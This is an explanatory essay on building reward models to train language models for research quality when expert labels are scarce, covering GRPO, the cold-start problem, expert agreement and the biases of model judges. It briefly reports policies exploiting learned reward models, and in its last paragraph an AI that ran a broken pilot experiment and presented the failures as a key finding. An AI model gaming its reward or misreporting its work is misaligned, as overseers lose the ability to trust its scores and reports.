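# Training a reward model for research quality from few human labels

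## Why a reward for research quality is hard to start

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, the attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers have used this method on language models since about 2019, first to produce summaries and chatbot answers that people liked better, and later to improve the models' mathematics and programming. Several groups now want to use it to train models that propose better research ideas, write better research plans or produce better papers. To do so, they need a way to score research when experts have labelled almost none of it.

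### The policy and the reward model

The *policy* is the model being trained. Given a prompt, such as a request for a way to make language models better at using software tools, it writes an output. A *reward model* reads the prompt and the output and returns a score, or in some versions picks the better of two outputs, and that result is the training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, explains that this is a simplified form of classical reinforcement learning. A game-playing program makes many moves and the game responds to each, whereas a language model usually gets one prompt, writes one complete output and receives one score for all of it.

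In an early example from OpenAI, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts by repeating three steps. They sampled summaries from several sources, including the current policy, and asked hired labellers which of two was better. They trained a reward model to predict those choices. Then they trained the policy to raise the reward model's score, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started, because the scores were unreliable for summaries very different from those the reward model had seen. They released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

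The labellers made choices and the policy needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every output a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives research plan A a score of 1.2 and plan B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the prediction is that an expert picks A 73% of the time. Training compares such predictions with what the expert did, using the loss

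$$L = -\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$$

If the expert picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the expert picks B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. In both cases training pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, and the push is proportional to the probability the model had given to the wrong outcome: 0.27 in the first case, 0.73 in the second. (The formula as Stiennon and colleagues printed it lacks the minus sign. Minimising that version would push the scores the wrong way.)

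The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction and the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing on its own. The scale has no natural zero and no unit of research quality. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A rising reward curve therefore shows only that the reward model scores later outputs higher.

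The usual test of a reward model is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of preference pairs (two outputs with a label for the better one) in which the model gives the labelled winner the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. The size of the gap does not matter, so a model that scores the winner 0.001 higher gets the same credit as one that scores it 5 higher.

### Rewarding an output relative to its group

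Many recent projects turn scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method trains a second large model to estimate what score to expect, then rewards the policy for beating the estimate. GRPO drops that second model. It samples several outputs for the same prompt, scores them all, and gives each one an advantage:

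$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Four plans with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training shifts the policy towards the last plan and away from the first. Groups in real training are larger; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question.

The arithmetic causes two problems when the reward is weak. If all outputs in a group get the same score, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If the four rewards are 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the advantages are again −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a difference of 0.01, which may be pure noise in the judge, as much weight in training as a difference that an expert would see at once.

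### Where a machine can check the answer

Mathematics and code avoid most of this. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on problems with known answers. The model put its final answer in a box, and a rule compared it with the correct one. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, with no human labelling of the reasoning. The team chose not to use a learned reward model for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. They did use one for general helpfulness, where they had no rule to check answers, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, since more steps risked the same exploitation. They said that a dependable reward is hard to build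 for tasks such as writing, and left the problem open.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) argues that research is harder to reward than proofs or code because feedback is slower. A program can check a proof or a piece of code in moments, but the real test of a research plan is to carry it out. In medicine, nobody can build a faithful simulator to test plans in, and letting a half-trained model learn from real trials would raise ethical problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of judgement about AI safety proposals, describes the same difficulty in AI safety, where part of the work is forecasting risks from systems that do not exist yet.

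Machine-learning research is a partial exception, because a computer can run the experiment. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs it on graphics processors (GPUs) and returns the result as the reward. One task was to improve a method for training a small model on mathematics, and the reward was accuracy on a validation set, or 0 if the run failed. Such training takes a lot of computing power. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same kind of training, reports 256 GPUs for each batch of ideas on that task and 1,024 on a pre-training task. One way to save compute is to predict which experiments are worth running. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a language model make this prediction for candidate solutions, and their research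 agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the predictor could run small pilot experiments.

Even a reward based on real results worked poorly as a training signal in Si and colleagues' experiments. Reinforcement learning raised the average reward, but the policy settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement, so the best ideas, which matter more for discovery, did not improve. The feedback was still good enough to guide a search to better ideas. An evolutionary search using the same kind of feedback, without changing the idea-writing model's weights, found a recipe that reached 69.4% against a baseline of 48.0%.

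### Four things "research quality" can mean

A high validation score is also only one kind of success. Research quality can mean a promising idea (worth someone's time), a sound plan (its method would answer the question), a successful experiment (what it tested worked) or a good paper (reviewers and later readers value it). A reward model learns whichever of these its labels measure, and they agree less than one might expect.

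The best evidence that ratings of research ideas poorly predict the quality of the finished work comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Before execution, the AI ideas averaged 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness, against 4.8 for the human ideas. After execution, the AI ideas fell to 4.1 and the human ideas stayed at 4.8. With only 43 projects, the final difference between the two groups is not statistically significant, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. Scores before and after execution correlated weakly in most cases.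 A reward model trained on the scores from before execution would have learned to favour the AI ideas.

That language model is old by now, but newer models show the same pattern. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals from six of them with papers that human researchers published in 2026. In a blinded review, experts rated the proposals below the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success.

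*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,099 real research proposals, tests whether language models can tell if a method is viable before anyone spends money on it. A sound plan can still be dull or lead to a null result. For finished papers, peer reviews and citations measure different things. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward models for research ideas, tested an evaluator that other researchers had trained on citation data. The evaluator's pairwise accuracy was 60.6% when citations defined the winner and 51.6%, close to guessing, when peer reviews did.

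### The cold-start loop

To train a reward model for any of these, someone needs labelled outputs. The outputs most worth labelling are good ones, and those come from a policy that is already good at research. The policy gets good by training against a reward, for which someone needs labelled outputs. This is the *cold start*: the stage at which a project needs a reward but has few or no expert labels of its own system's work. (*DeepSeek-R1* uses the term for something else, a few thousand starter examples that the developers show the policy before reinforcement learning.)

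In the extreme case, the policy never succeeds, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce because every output in a group scores zero and none is above the mean. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studied this case on a graph-search puzzle. When the starting model solved no instances, more sophisticated algorithms did not help, including ones with denser rewards or bonuses for variety. Mixing in easy instances did help, because the model could solve a few of those and build on them.

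Research differs from the puzzle because a current language model with no special training will write a plausible research plan for almost any prompt, and almost any judge will give it some score above zero. Training can therefore proceed, and the reward curve may well go up. But the differences between the judge's scores may be mostly noise, and nothing in the training run will reveal that.

Reward models built for chatbot training are poor at measuring research quality. Xin and colleagues tested eight general-purpose reward models on pairs of ideas taken from conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected. All eight picked the accepted idea between 48% and 52% of the time, which is close to chance. On pairs that set a human idea against a model-written one, they agreed with experts only 8% to 41% of the time, because they were strongly biased towards model-written text. Training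 a policy against such a reward model would reward it for sounding like a language model.

Training a reward model can start before the policy produces good research. Bradley-Terry training only needs pairs in which one output is better than the other, and an expert can rank two mediocre plans. The reward model then learns the difference between poor and mediocre, and has to extrapolate as the policy improves. *DeepSeekMath* dealt with this by retraining the reward model on fresh outputs from the policy, with 10% of older data mixed in. That is easy in mathematics, where a rule can label each new batch, but in research every batch needs new judgements, and expert ones are slow and expensive.

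### When a rise in reward is meaningful

A rise in reward is *meaningful* if it predicts a rise in quality, as measured by experts or results outside the training loop. Pairwise accuracy alone cannot show this, because it is measured on a fixed set of pairs, while a policy in training keeps producing outputs unlike those pairs and drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that continued optimisation against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

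Goel and colleagues ran the kind of check the definition requires. Their reward came from inside the loop, where a frozen copy of the starting model graded each plan against a rubric, a list of requirements that another model had extracted from a published paper. This reward could have risen without the plans improving. Machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training, and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals. This is evidence that the rise in reward reflected sounder plans. The experts read the plans but did not carry them out, so it is unknown whether the rise also reflected more successful experiments, and the ideation–execution results are a reason to doubt it.

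Such a project can use human data in three places, and the number of expert labels it needs depends on where they are used.

- **Starting the reward.** A small seed set of expert labels helps to choose or instruct the first judge. The question at this stage is coarse, such as whether the judge beats guessing or which of two sets of instructions works better.
- **Training the reward.** Here the pairs have to teach a model what good research looks like, and the numbers run to thousands or tens of thousands.
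- **Checking the reward.** These are held-out expert comparisons, which stay out of all training. How many a project needs depends on how small an improvement it wants to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the model.

Goel and colleagues used no expert labels for starting or training, but spent 225 hours of expert time on the final check. Xin and colleagues trained their reward model on 19,670 pairs that an automatic pipeline assembled, partly from old peer reviews and citation counts. They used commissioned expert judgement only for testing, with 100 labelled pairs and a trial on 60 topics in which experts compared the ideas that different judges had selected. Stiennon and colleagues instead trained on tens of thousands of human comparisons, which is feasible when the task is reading a Reddit post.

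*TASTE* has 92 pairs, which leave an uncertainty of about ten percentage points on any one model's score. That is enough pairs to show that the best model, at 60%, falls short of the estimated 77% for human researchers, but too few to rank the models against each other. Training a reward model would take far more. A project that trained on those 92 pairs anyway could no longer use them as a check, because a reward model's score on its own training pairs is weak evidence of how well it will judge the next plan the policy writes.

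## What an expert label costs and how often experts agree

An expert label is worth paying for only if other experts would tend to agree with it. Experts often disagree about research proposals. TASTE is the most detailed attempt so far to get reliable labels for such proposals, and its 92 pairs took roughly 90 hours of researchers' time.

### Ninety hours for 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in empirical AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and wrote a question that might have prompted it. The team added some questions of its own, kept 45 in total, and had the same model write new proposals for them. Each question ended up with three proposals of a page or less, 135 in all.

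Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (what a full-time safety researcher might pitch). Four researchers scored the proposals for each prompt. They first scored alone and marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores. The pairs never discussed the proposals with each other, so each could serve as an outside check on the other.

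This is how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt matched the preferences of the other pair:

| | Weak confidence | Medium | Strong | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which went from 53% to 49% over all labels, a difference well within the noise. The meaning of "strong" seems to have changed, since researchers who still felt sure after arguing with a colleague agreed more often with people outside the conversation. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, so the conversation probably added something that averaging does not.

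For the benchmark, the team kept only labels given with strong confidence after the discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Requiring the two-point difference raised agreement from 68% to 83% on pairs from the same prompt, but left only 18 comparisons. To get more pairs, the team also matched proposals from different prompts when the same researcher had scored both. The final set has 92 pairs, 74 of them with proposals from different prompts, and held-out researchers agreed with the labels 77% of the time.

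The 77% estimate is somewhat uncertain. For many mixed pairs, no held-out researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared one person's score for the first with another's score for the second. In only 50 pairs had a single held-out researcher scored both, and agreement on those was 83%. The team also limited each proposal to ten pairs, and the estimate could have been between 70% and 82% depending on which pairs they dropped. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

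Each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring five prompts and another 60 discussing them, so four researchers spent ten hours on every five prompts. The 45 prompts made nine such batches and took 90 hours, or just under an hour per final pair. Each researcher spent only about six minutes reading and scoring each proposal and four discussing it, but the time per final pair was much higher because so few pairs survived the filters. At that rate, labelling the 19,670 pairs on which Xin and colleagues trained their reward model would take one person almost ten years of full-time work.

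A project could lower the cost per pair by letting each scored proposal appear in more pairs. Without the cap on appearances, the same 90 hours would have produced 166 pairs. But one proposal would have appeared in 40 of them, and a reward model could do well on those 40 by learning one fact about that proposal.

### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. Over a third came from problems that more time or clearer writing could fix. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. In another 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 5%, it was unclear how far the proposal answered the question.

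A larger share of the disagreements were more fundamental. In 23% of cases, the researchers made different predictions about experimental results, such as whether a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. The remaining 19% fitted no category. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) leave detectable traces, because she saw it as the simple first step. Her partner thought it was unoriginal, and both kept their rankings after hearing each other out.

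Misreadings add noise that averages out as labels accumulate. Differences in weighting don't average out in the same way, because a reward model trained on both researchers' labels learns a compromise between their tastes, possibly one that neither would endorse.

### What noise does to the value of a label

Agreement rates can be turned into a rough measure of how much a label is worth. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher picks it with probability p, making mistakes independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

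$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2A - 1 = (2p-1)^2$$

A label's edge over a coin flip is 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a label that is always right. Agreement of 53% implies an edge of about 0.24, so a raw label is right 62% of the time. Agreement of 68% implies an edge of 0.6, so a raw label is right 80% of the time.

Suppose a reward model has to learn that good plans tend to include a control condition, and that when only one plan in a pair has a control, that plan is truly better 60% of the time. Perfect labels for these pairs would split 60 to 40 in favor of the plan with the control. Labels that are right 80% of the time would split 56 to 44, and labels that are right 62% of the time would split about 52.5 to 47.5.

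Distinguishing a split from chance at two standard errors takes about 1/e² pairs, where e is the split's distance from one half. For a 60/40 split, that is 100 pairs with perfect labels, about 280 with labels that are 80% accurate, and about 1,670 with labels that are 62% accurate. A label with accuracy p therefore has (2p − 1)² the value of a perfect one. This fraction equals 2A − 1, where A is the rate at which two experts agree. It is 0.36 at 68% agreement and 0.06 at 53%, a sixfold difference.

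Before discussion, the researchers gave 370 preferences between proposals for the same prompt. At 0.06 perfect labels each, these are worth about 22 perfect labels. The 65 strong-confidence preferences from after the discussion, at 0.36 each, are worth about 23. Discussion and filtering therefore produced a much smaller set with about the same total information, and took 90 hours, compared with 54 for solo scoring. On these figures, a project that wants training data would do better to skip the discussion and label more proposals.

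These figures are too uncertain to settle the question. With 53% measured agreement, the true rate could be 50%, which would make the raw labels worth nothing, or 58%, which would make them worth about 60 perfect labels. For the 68% figure, the true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 80%, which would make the filtered set worth between 8 and 39 perfect labels. These ranges are too narrow because they are calculated as if the comparisons were independent. The 370 preferences cover at most 135 different pairs, and one researcher gave about half of the strong-confidence labels.

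The assumption that p is the same for every pair also fails. If a typical researcher is right 62% of the time, even a perfect label would match that researcher only 62% of the time, but the strong-confidence labels matched 68% of the time. Unless that difference is luck, filtering must have selected pairs that were easier for everyone, as well as more knowledgeable researchers. Easy pairs are fine for testing whether a judge has any sense of quality, but less useful for teaching a reward model to separate two decent plans.

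Extra training labels should generally go to new pairs, and this conclusion is less sensitive to the exact numbers. If three researchers label the same pair and the majority decides, the result is worth about 0.13 of a perfect label. If each labels a different pair, the three labels are worth 0.18 in total, and a language model can write the new proposals at little cost. Repeated labels make more sense for a final check, where each verdict has to be trustworthy.

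In a side experiment by Baig and colleagues, researchers compared model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each kind won about half the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only about half the time, as they would have if they had flipped coins. A label's value is zero at 50% agreement, so the even split is not evidence that the two kinds of proposal are equally good.

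### Conference reviewers do little better

The task might explain these rates, since the researchers had only a few minutes with a one-page plan. Peer reviewers get a finished paper with results and far more time. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice tested its reviewers' consistency by sending a random tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%. Accepting papers at random at the same rate would have led to disagreement on 35% of papers. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

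According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), these two experiments are still the only direct measurements. Huang estimates from public scores that two committees at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend.

Accept-or-reject decisions are hard to compare with preferences between two proposals, but review scores can be converted. If scores are roughly bell-shaped and two judges' scores have correlation r, the judges put a random pair of papers in the same order with probability

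$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

At NeurIPS 2021, the two committees' average scores, each from about four reviews, had a correlation of 0.575. If the scores are normally distributed, the committees would order a random pair of papers the same way about 70% of the time. Single reviews agree much less. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that two first-round readings of the same paper had a correlation of 0.27 at ICLR 2023 and 0.19 at ICLR 2027.

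| Judgement | Agreement on which is better | Value of one label (2A − 1) | Expert time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE, all labels before discussion | 53% | 0.06 | 6 minutes |
| One ICLR 2027 review | 56% | 0.12 | about 3 hours |
| One ICLR 2023 review | 59% | 0.17 | about 3 hours |
| TASTE, strong confidence after discussion | 68% | 0.36 | 10 minutes |
| NeurIPS 2021 committee average | 70% | 0.39 | about four reviews |
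| TASTE, final 92 pairs | 77% | 0.54 | 10 minutes |

The three hours are an assumption by Arbuzov and colleagues. At that rate, the first round of ICLR 2027 took 188 working years. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the TASTE figures leave out ties and the last one comes from pairs chosen for a wide gap. Still, reviewers who have an afternoon with a full paper agree with each other only slightly more often than the TASTE researchers did after six minutes, so more reading time alone does not seem to increase agreement much.

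Agreement depends more on how widely the papers vary in quality. It fell at ICLR between 2023 and 2025 because the papers became closer in quality, with fewer clear accepts and more papers near the threshold. Reviewers' ratings of the same paper did not become more scattered. Agreement also falls among the top papers. Of the submissions that two NeurIPS 2021 committees both reviewed, one committee chose 29 for talks and spotlights and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

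This is a problem for training a policy with GRPO, because the outputs in a group will often be close in quality, and they may get closer as the policy improves and its worst outputs disappear. Experts will probably agree less about such groups than about a mix of good and bad proposals, so agreement may fall below the level measured at the start of a project.

The conference data also show why it matters who checks the labels. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors had replied and reviewers had seen one another's comments. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated these score changes without adding new information about the papers, agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that deserved their place fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real replies do contain information, so the true effect could be better. At NeurIPS 2021, where the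 second committee was outside the discussion, the correlation between committees barely changed, from 0.575 to 0.586.

Agreement among people who have talked to each other is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and TASTE was right to check its labels against the other pair. But even separate groups can share a bias. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by counting references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. In the formula above, a bias that everyone shares raises A without raising p.

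### Rating arguments instead of whole proposals

Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrower. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains short texts that defend a position in philosophy, decision theory, AI safety and similar fields, together with critiques of each text. Raters judged how central the point each critique attacked was, how strongly the critique countered that point, whether its claims were correct and how clear it was, and then gave an overall score between 0 and 1. They did not have to decide whether the position was true.

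Rating a short text and critique took 5 to 15 minutes. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. At ten minutes per rating, that is around 360 hours of work, most of it by Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the critiques.

To test the ratings, four people independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings, under instructions to change a score only because of the critique itself, never because they were outnumbered. Before the meetings, their scores differed from the final group average by 0.08 to 0.13 on average, depending on the rater. Afterwards, they differed by 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17.

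Some of this convergence is built in, since the average included the raters' own final scores. Having a rater review her own scores took less expert time and did nearly as well. Cooper went back over most of her ratings before any discussion, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.12 to 0.08. For a project with few expert hours, a second look by the same person may be a better use of time than a meeting of four.

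Epoch AI, a research group that publishes model scores on this dataset, reports an estimated ceiling of 0.85, which is the correlation that ideal ratings would have with the experts' average. If that is right, two independent sets of such expert ratings would correlate at about 0.72 (0.85 squared), well above the 0.575 correlation between the NeurIPS committees.

Part of the gap exists because many of the model-written critiques are plainly weak, and experts easily agree about those. But the raters also agreed closely on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. Most of the disagreements that were hard to resolve were about what a text meant. This somewhat supports asking experts about parts of a research plan rather than its overall merit, at least where the parts together cover what one cares about.

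### How models did on the same pairs

Language models are a poor substitute on TASTE for expert labels, which take an hour each. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%, and almost every model was within the range that guessing could produce. Held-out researchers agreed with the labels 77% of the time, but comparing them with the models is not quite fair, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a partner while each model judged alone. A judge could also score above 77%. If the labels and the held-out researchers are equally accurate, 77% agreement means that the labels are right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would score about 87%.

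Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. No other model improved with more effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

Adding examples of the researchers' own scores and comments to the scoring instructions raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 48% to 54%, but lowered Claude Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models' written explanations suggest that one reason for the mixed results is that they often picked up crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a given researcher seemed to like, and applied them to the new pair.

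Baig and colleagues identified two biases that matter for a reward. The first is position bias. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points on average. The benchmark averages over both orders, and a training run would have to do the same, which means judging each pair twice.

The second bias is towards proposals that answer the question most directly, even though the instructions said to ignore this. It shows up when both proposals respond to the same question. With the question visible, Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs from different prompts but only 31% of pairs from the same prompt. Hiding the question raised its accuracy on same-prompt pairs to 47%, while held-out researchers were right on 82% of them. There are only 18 same-prompt pairs, so the exact numbers mean little, but nearly all the models did badly on them,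 and GRPO uses a judge to compare outputs for the same prompt.

When the team asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more novel, their answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. The models' preferences instead followed their judgments of importance, which barely correlated with the researchers' preferences. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from how they weigh qualities such as novelty and importance, and instructions can change that weighting with less effort than training can.

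## Using a prompted model as the first judge

A project with no expert labels can get a reward signal on its first day by prompting a general language model to judge each output. On TASTE, such judges barely beat guessing, so it matters how the project prompts them and uses their judgments.

### From instructions to a reward

A project first has to write instructions for the judge, because "good research" has several meanings and an unguided model may mix them. Ho and colleagues' instructions for SoundnessBench are typical. They told the model to act as an expert reviewer, gave it a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and defined two classes. "Low" was for vague hypotheses, missing controls or weak metrics, and "high" was for clear hypotheses with proper baselines. The model had to write a justification, then the class, then its confidence from 1 to 5. The order matters because a language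 model generates text in sequence, so it can't base the class on a justification it hasn't written yet. One flaw in the instructions is that they describe the low class as a weak scientific contribution, which is broader than an unsound method, so a model could follow them faithfully and still judge something slightly different from soundness.

The judge can score outputs one at a time or compare them in pairs. Scoring a group of eight plans takes eight calls, but a judge that gives nearly everything 7 out of 10 produces ties, and a tied group gives GRPO no training signal. In a comparison, the judge has to choose, and any leniency it shows equally to both plans cancels out. But eight plans make 28 pairs, which take 56 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. With 64 outputs per prompt, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, it would take 4,032 calls. Comparing each plan with one fixed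 reference plan, in both orders, takes only 16 calls for a group of eight, but it barely separates the plans once nearly all of them beat the reference.

Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects position bias, which moved some models' probabilities by 25 points on TASTE. Suppose a judge gives plan A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 55%, so position shifted each verdict by 15 points. Showing each pair once in a random order would remove the bias on average, but each verdict would still be off by 15 points, and GRPO would treat that error as a difference between plans. Swapping the order doesn't correct biases that depend on the text itself, such as a preference for longer plans.

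Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same judge can also reach different verdicts on the same plan. Averaging the verdicts from several samples reduces this variation. It also turns yes-or-no verdicts into a graded score, so five approvals in eight samples give 0.625.

The last step turns the verdicts into a reward. If the judge scores each plan separately, the reward can be the mean of that plan's scores. If it compares plans, the reward can be a plan's average probability of beating the others in its group. These probabilities average 0.5 in every group, however good the policy has become, so the reward curve stays flat. To measure progress, the project has to compare new plans with a fixed set, such as plans the model wrote before training.

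### How well models spot an unsound plan

To build SoundnessBench, Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR from 2022 to 2026. ICLR reviewers give soundness a separate score, and the team kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores. They labeled papers with an average soundness score of 3 or more as sound and those with 2 or less as unsound, and dropped those in between.

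Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, staying close to the original wording and leaving out the results. Other models split each extract into individual claims and checked them against the paper, and the team kept extracts with at least 70% of their claims supported. This left 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals. One unsound proposal was to use the absolute-value function inside neural networks and test it only on MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits.

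Twelve models judged the proposals. With the standard instructions, they approved 92% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then tried stricter instructions, which told the judge to answer "low" unless the evidence of rigour was clear. The approval rate fell to 20% for unsound proposals and 36% for sound ones.

A reward needs sound plans to score above unsound ones, and the approval rates show how often that would happen. Take one sound and one unsound proposal at random. The judge ranks them correctly if it approves only the sound one and wrongly if it approves only the unsound one. Any other outcome is a tie, which counts as a coin flip. If s is the share of sound proposals that the judge approves and u the share of unsound ones, then

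$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1 + s - u}{2}$$

| Judge | Instructions | Sound approved | Unsound approved | Implied pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 models | Standard | 92% | 74% | 59% |
| Mean of 12 models | Strict | 36% | 20% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 75% | 35% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | Strict | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 97% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Strict | 66% | 28% | 69% |
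| LLaMA-3.3-70B | Standard | 99% | 98% | 51% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | Strict | 76% | 61% | 58% |

On average, the strict instructions changed how many plans the models approved but hardly changed how well they told the two kinds of plan apart. The effect on individual models was larger. GPT-5.4 was the best judge with the standard instructions, but with the strict ones it rejected every plan, which made it useless as a judge. Claude Opus 4.6 improved with the strict instructions. A project can catch the worst cases without labels by checking each judge's approval rate, since a judge that approves 99% of plans, or none, cannot rank them.

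Near-universal approval would also waste most of a training run. If four of the eight plans in a group were unsound and the judge's errors were independent, LLaMA-3.3-70B with the standard instructions would approve all eight about 90% of the time, giving them all the same verdict. Claude Opus 4.6 would do so about 24% of the time. Finer scores or repeated samples would break some of these ties, and might give better accuracy than the table implies. But the benchmark leaves out middling papers, so its pairs are probably easier to tell apart than two plans from the same policy.

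The ICLR reviewers had read full papers with results, while the models saw only the proposals. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models saw, one researcher per proposal. The models approved 65% of the proposals that these experts called unsound, the same rate as when the reviewers' labels were used for those 327. The published percentages imply that the experts called 241 of the proposals unsound and that about two thirds of the models' approvals were for proposals an expert had rejected. The percentages also imply that the experts and the reviewers agreed on only 80% of the proposals, so some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

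Several obvious remedies for this leniency failed. In the Qwen3.5 family, increasing the judge's size from 2 billion to 35 billion parameters lowered the share of unsound proposals it rejected from 31% to 19%. A version from before instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, was as lenient as the tuned one. A system that looked up related literature still approved 66% of unsound proposals at its most balanced setting.

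GPT-5.4 did detect gross errors, but it was less sensitive to subtle flaws. When Ho and colleagues edited 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Such a judge is still fairly useful for a cold start, because an untrained policy may make many gross errors, which the judge can help to train away. As the plans improve, the judge will miss a larger share of the remaining flaws.

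All twelve models are older than today's best, but Claude Fable 5 scored only 60% on TASTE, so there is little reason to think that newer models have solved the problem.

### Judges that prefer their own work

A judge may also favour text like its own, or overlook mistakes that it would make itself. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same test, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. A judge prone to the same mistake would probably reward that report.

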